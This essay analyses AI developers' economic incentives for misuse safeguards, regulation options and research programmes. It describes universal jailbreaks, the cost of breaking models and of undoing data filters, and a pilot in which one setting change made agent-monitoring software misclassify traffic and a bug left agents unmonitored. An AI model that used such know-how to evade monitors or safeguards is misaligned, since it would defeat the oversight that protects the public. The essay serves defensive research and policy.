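Real developers care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its founders were also due to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside investors would struggle to force a cut in safeguards. These arrangements let Anthropic spend more on safeguards than the model predicts, but don't require it to spend any particular amount.

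### A rival who gains from any delay

Competition makes it harder for a developer to delay a release to improve safeguards. Suppose two developers each have a model ready for release, and another month's work on either model's classifiers would prevent $500 million of harm from that model. Each developer bears a tenth of the harm from its own model, so waiting saves it $50 million. If both wait, each loses $20 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses another $80 million in sales to its rival.

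The table shows how one developer fares, compared with both releasing immediately:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | Gains $30 million | Loses $50 million |
| Developer releases now | Gains $80 million | No change |

Whatever the rival does, the developer makes more money by releasing now. The rival faces the same choice, so both release, although each would have been $30 million better off if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public bears most of the $1 billion of extra harm, which the two companies could have prevented by giving up $40 million in sales.

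In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might use a model days from release to help create bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company was hurrying to keep up with competitors' launches at the time.

A year later, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company raised $30 billion the same month. The policy covered more than misuse, but the change fits the table, since a company that loses by waiting alone has good reason to promise to wait only if others do. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October share prospectus, which treated slowing down as something for the industry to do together.

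### When safeguards make money

The opposing view is that safeguards and capability are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A developer earns little from a model too dangerous to release, so it needs stronger safeguards to sell stronger models.

Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion a year if anyone could use it, but only $1 billion if the developer limited it to vetted organisations. Safeguards good enough for a public release would then be worth $9 billion a year to the developer, even if it bore none of the harm from misuse. For a stronger model that could earn $20 billion from a public release and $2 billion from vetted organisations, they would be worth $18 billion. The $60 million that society wanted the developer to spend is less than 1% of either amount.

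Anthropic's behaviour in spring 2026 supports this argument. In April it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of Mythos Preview. Less than three months later it was selling a model of the same class to everyone, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. In between, it doubled its cybersecurity safeguards team. The prospect of a public launch gave it a strong commercial reason to do so, though it may also have had other motives.

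Anthropic's decision to block biology requests broadly shows how the same incentive can go wrong. The commercial incentive was to make Fable 5 safe enough to sell, and a crude filter was enough for that. Anthropic earned revenue weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise classifier, while biologists, who had no say, went without its best model.

The third piece of evidence, a pause in releases, is the most striking because it cost Anthropic sales. By November 2026, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

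News reports often confused the release pause with a separate decision in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time. Only the release pause is direct evidence about misuse safeguards, and in his statement about it Amodei didn't say how long it would last or how good the classifiers had to become.

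The two-company model predicts that no company would pause alone, but Anthropic did while OpenAI and Google kept releasing updates. The pause may have cost less than the model assumes, because Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other current models stayed on sale. Amodei still called such delays costly. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he considers even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

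Anthropic may also benefit from being seen to wait. Amodei's essay describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward, Amodei writes. If good engineers prefer a careful employer, Anthropic recovers part of what it spends on safeguards by hiring better staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want the job.

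Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence of how investors saw it, because it covers one morning's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks, and especially because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had been circulating all weekend. Investors haven't reliably rewarded safety policies. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a public rating of Anthropic's policy fell to 1.7, in the "weak" range, in October 2025, and the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion.

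The record supports the complements argument for developers that refuse to release models they consider too dangerous, but each developer decides for itself what counts as too dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were on sale in July 2026 even though their outer filters blocked none of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests. If a company can sell a model without strong safeguards, adding them brings in little revenue, and the company still bears only a small share of the harm from misuse.

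A developer can also profit from a model without releasing it. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep their strongest future models internal, according to an Axios investigation described in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). Keeping a model internal prevents most misuse by outsiders. But if the model speeds up the company's own research, the company can keep building stronger models for some time without the safeguards it would need to sell them.

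### Making every developer wait

A shared minimum standard addresses the two-company problem. If both developers have to finish the month's work before release, each ends up $30 million better off than if both had released immediately. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could serve as that shared minimum.

Each company could still gain $50 million by secretly breaking such an agreement while its rival kept to it, so a promise isn't enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a similar point about the companies' temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that pacing has to be "predictable" and "verifiable" across frontier developers, and that companies must use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

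Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It could agree on technical details much faster than a legislature. But a voluntary body can't bind a company that stays out, and the three founders don't include the developer of Grok, the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's test. The founders might also agree on a standard they already meet.

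Mandatory testing would make the complements argument apply to every developer. If a model couldn't go on sale until outsiders had tested its safeguards, each developer's revenue would depend on passing, even if the developer would otherwise have released the model without strong protection. Amodei has called for mandatory testing since at least June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an earlier essay. Under the November proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

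The main risk is that developers will build safeguards to pass the test, so testers would need to be free to adapt their attacks, and the test would need a limit on false positives.

Liability increases the share of the harm that the developer pays for. In the earlier example, raising that share from a tenth to a half would increase the developer's spending on safeguards from $30 million to $50 million and cut the remaining harm from $125 million to $31 million. The government wouldn't have to decide which safeguards to require, because the developer would have a reason to look for the cheapest ones that work.

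But courts act after the harm, and only if someone can prove that the model contributed to it. A company also can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest for the worst catastrophes. Insurance could cover part of the gap, if insurers can price an event that has never happened. Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation, and argues that neither liability nor regulation is enough without the other. Mowshowitz agrees. A minimum standard could also help courts, since a company that fell below it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

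Public funding suits work that no single company has enough reason to pay for. Suppose a $10 million project to build a better set of test attacks would save four developers $4 million each. Together they would save $16 million, but none would pay for the project alone. Published safeguard research has the same problem, because competitors can use it for free. Governments could pay for shared tests and independent red teams, as Britain already does with AISI. But they shouldn't pay for a company's ordinary classifiers, because the company profits from the model those classifiers protect.

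### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics suspect that large developers want rules because rules would hurt smaller competitors more. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for the companies already there. An earlier blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), argues that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, since its billions in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

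Mandatory testing would burden small companies more than large ones. If it cost $5 million per model, it would take about 0.03% of one quarter's revenue at Anthropic, but a tenth of a year's revenue at a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million. The effect of delays would be even more unequal. A company with $131 billion in the bank can wait three months for a tester to become available, while a start-up might run out of money before then.

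Most of this harm is avoidable. Rules can be limited to models above a certain level of capability, which few small companies can afford to train. Governments can pay for the tests or charge according to revenue, and set deadlines for testers as well as developers. A newcomer could meet a standard like FAR.AI's without inventing new defences. Anthropic has argued that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers, though the same rules can still cost some developers much more than others.

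The objection is much stronger when the incumbents write the standard. A body run by three of the largest developers could require an expensive form of monitoring that all three already have, even if a cheaper method worked as well. Outside experts and smaller companies should therefore have a say in the standard, and someone without a competing model should decide which companies meet it.

National rules also have limited reach over foreign developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks from AI very small would probably take international coordination, because America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required. Lifland is mainly concerned with losing control of AI systems. A national rule can do more on its own against misuse, because it can cover foreign companies that sell access to their models in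 the country, but it can't do much about a foreign open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

Mandatory testing against a public minimum standard looks like the best of these remedies for weapons and major cyberattacks, because it acts before the harm and removes the advantage of releasing first. Liability suits fraud and other misuse better, where cases are common enough for courts to handle and small enough for companies to pay for. Neither would change a developer's spending much if the tests were easy to pass, so publicly funding skilled, independent attackers to test safeguards may be the cheapest way to make the other remedies work.

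## Research programmes meant to improve safeguards

Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute (AISI) researches safeguards and funds other people's research on them. Its paper *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* names three problems: misuse of hosted models, attacks that hijack other people's AI systems through poisoned data or hidden instructions, and misuse of open-weight models. For hosted models, AISI counts fixing new weaknesses quickly as a safeguard, alongside safety training, monitors and vetted access.

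The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls for safeguards that are harder to bypass, standard ways to test them, and protections that survive attempts to modify a model. GovAI's August 2026 report, published with the Safe AI Forum, sets research priorities for each of five practices: data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and pre-deployment evaluation, which also guides the design of the other four.

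More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes gaps in the evidence and leaves policymakers to choose what to fund. It notes slow progress on worst-case robustness, meaning how well a system withstands the best attack anyone can find.

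All these groups want better tests of safeguards, but they disagree about how much to rely on prevention. In 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* made society's resilience one of its four main research areas because growing misuse had exposed gaps in prevention. On that view, funders should weigh DNA-order screening and faster software patching against classifiers when deciding what to fund. GovAI's five practices, by contrast, all concern the model, access to it or the decision to release it.

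The Singapore group and the Frontier Model Forum also differ on data filtering. The Singapore group wants developers to share filters for weapons-related text, and calls filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. The Forum's June 2025 report, which predates the main filtering experiments, warned that removing all dual-use material would severely damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer other safeguards to fall back on than developers of hosted models.

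### Telling dual-use work from harmful work

The Forum suggests reducing both missed attacks and needless blocks by combining several detection methods and adjusting their sensitivity based on the context and the user's history.

A good experiment would use pairs of similarly worded requests on the same subject, one from a legitimate project and one from a weapons project. A classifier and a panel of biologists would both try to tell them apart, first from the text alone and then with the sender's verified employer and past requests. The classifier has improved if it catches more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones. Such a test would have made Anthropic's August 2026 biology update much easier to judge, because the company reported that fallbacks fell but did not report a miss rate.

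The panel's score would show how much room is left for improvement. If biologists could identify the harmful request from the text in only 60% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%, a better text classifier would probably help little, and the money should go to vetting users instead. Researchers should also write the pairs in several languages, since chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data.

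### Connecting the pieces of a divided task

Judging a request by a customer's history requires storing that history, which many business customers object to. The Forum wants research on monitoring that gives developers enough visibility while respecting privacy. The Singapore group also raises the problem of coordinated misuse by many AI agents, which a monitor that follows one agent at a time could miss.

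Testers could run 100 simulated attack projects through a monitored service, splitting each across several accounts and weeks. One monitor would see complete logs, and the other only what a privacy-preserving system reveals. Researchers would compare how many projects each monitor caught before the last step, with both set to raise the same number of false alerts. Another team would try to reconstruct customers' private text from the alerts.

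If the first monitor caught 70 projects and the second caught 65, privacy would reduce protection only slightly. If the first caught only ten, access to the logs would not be the main difficulty, and developers would have a weaker case for demanding them.

### Protection that survives release

The Singapore group wants developers to try retraining an open-weight model to be harmful before releasing it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This is useful evidence about those models, but they may simply have been too weak to be dangerous, in which case the same protections could fail on a stronger model.

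A better test of the protections would be to give independent teams the model's weights, suitable text and a fixed budget, and let them use any method to restore the missing knowledge. A team would succeed if its model answered expert questions as well as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Repeating the test with budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and with models of several sizes, would show whether the protection gets stronger as models grow.

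Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing one well-known filter costs under $100 for someone who already has the removed text. Raising that cost to $10,000 would deter many individuals but few organised groups. The teams should also be free to let the model read the papers left out of its training data, because filtered models can use facts supplied in the prompt.

### Predicting the next attack

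Adversarial training mostly covers attacks that developers have already seen. One crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers may still learn little from these examples about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers could find out which tests predict resistance to new attacks by scoring a group of protected models on several measures, such as the cost of finding a jailbreak, the success rate per attempt and the hours an expert needs. They would store exact copies of the models and, a year later, attack them with techniques invented in the meantime. They could then see which of the original scores best predicted how the models ranked in resisting the new attacks.

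This needs more than a few models. With four, a random ranking has a one in 24 chance of being exactly right, and FAR.AI's test could not rank its top two models against each other. Hosted systems also change constantly, so companies would have to keep old versions, including their classifiers, for the testers.

### Measuring harm prevented

A classifier's score doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier prevented. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". To make such a case, a developer can argue either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards keep attackers from using that ability.

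The Forum describes early attempts to estimate the remaining risk by combining test results with experts' estimates of attackers' number, skill and persistence. Researchers then vary each number to see which most affects the result. In the invented safety case described earlier, the share of persistent attackers greatly affected the estimated risk, so a better estimate of that share could be more useful than another month of red-teaming.

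A laboratory trial could directly measure part of the safeguards' effect. Hong and colleagues compared people without AI to people using models with the classifiers switched off, which measured uplift but not the value of safeguards. A new trial could add a third group that uses the same models with every safeguard on and is free to try jailbreaking them. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much of the models' help the safeguards removed.

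Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of people succeeded with the unguarded model and 10% with the guarded one, researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require 600 people, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The trial would also need tasks on which the unguarded model clearly helps, since otherwise there is no harm to prevent. Simulated computer networks would make a cyber version much cheaper. Neither version would measure how many people safeguards deter from trying.

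### What outsiders can do

*Position*, the paper on censorship, also compares what it takes to change a model at each stage. It rates the computing power needed for pretraining filters as very high, and a researcher needs the whole training pipeline as well. Controls on a running model need little computing power and much less expertise. Outsiders can therefore do a lot of useful work on classifiers and attacks, but they need developers' help for the most realistic experiments.

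| Research | What outsiders can do alone | What they need from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separating dual-use from harmful requests | Write matched requests and test open classifiers | Real traffic and users' histories |
| Detecting divided tasks | Simulate accounts and attacks | Realistic background traffic |
| Protecting open weights | Try to undo the protections of released models | Filtered and unfiltered twins at frontier scale |
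| Predicting new attacks | Store open models with open classifiers | Old versions of hosted systems |
| Measuring harm prevented | Run trials with open-weight models | Frontier models with safeguards off |

Grants for this work are fairly small. The AI Security Institute (AISI) Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project, sometimes with computing power, according to the institute's *Grants* page. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts the fund's total at £5 million, enough for 25 of the largest grants, and misuse is only one of the subjects the fund covers. By comparison, The Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI supports, offers up to £1 million per project and awarded over £27 million in its first round for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

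A £200,000 grant would pay for many attempts to undo a filter, but probably not for an eight-week laboratory trial with 600 people.

### Whether research is the bottleneck

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the main problem is that companies don't use the defences they already know about. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The Singapore group partly agrees, finding that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that in child safety the science is fairly mature while adoption and common standards lag behind.

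By late 2025, however, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it later broke GPT-5.6, one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Even if every company copied the best current safeguards, AISI's experts could presumably still break all of them.

The two findings concern different attackers. FAR.AI's estimate of at least $14,200 to break GPT-5.6 Sol applies to someone who searches through combinations of known techniques. AISI's experts took six hours to break GPT-5.5, or $1,200 of work at an assumed $200 an hour. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and few attackers have AISI's skill or its help from developers. Still, a safeguard that is expensive to break by automated search can be cheap for an expert to break.

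Whether the greater need is adoption or better methods also depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 lacked the effective outer filters that competing models already had, so adoption was clearly the problem. Biology needs better methods, because experts can still jailbreak well-defended models and the safeguards still block legitimate scientists. Open-weight models depend most on research because all known protections can be removed with few resources.

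Adopting existing safeguards is probably the quickest way to reduce misuse of hosted models, but that's a poor reason to postpone research, because new methods take time to reach products. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. Research can also settle questions fairly quickly. In May 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* called the effectiveness of filtering training data an open question. Within months, experiments showed that filtering could keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a small model, though not permanently.

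Some safeguards fail even when the research behind them exists and has been adopted. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers were switched off on its contractor platforms, and attacking the public version of Claude would not have revealed this.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by GovAI researchers and their co-authors, proposes a way to find such faults. Independent assessors would work inside AI companies, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Banks and nuclear plants already have resident inspectors.

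In the first pilot in March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

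Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence for assessors, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Companies could remove sensitive information from the reports but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. Eventually, assessors could report the worst cases to a government body.

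Assessors had less power than this in the pilots. When METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report.

The proposal is mainly about how companies use AI internally, and its list of possible extensions doesn't specifically include the safeguards that protect public models from misuse. Adding them would be simple. An assessor could list every route to a model, including those for staff and contractors, send the same harmless test message through each, and check that the classifier blocks it and the log records it. Assessors could also run the divided-task experiment on real traffic without taking any data off site, although customers who object to Anthropic's staff reading their conversations may object to assessors too.

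Finding assessors will be harder, because few organisations can do this work and those that can also test models before release. Assessors who spend years at one company may grow too close to its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, as nuclear regulators do, or having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

Hosting assessors is voluntary, and the companies that most need them may be the slowest to invite them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have committed to hosting them, and their companies' models did best in FAR.AI's test. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has signalled only general support.
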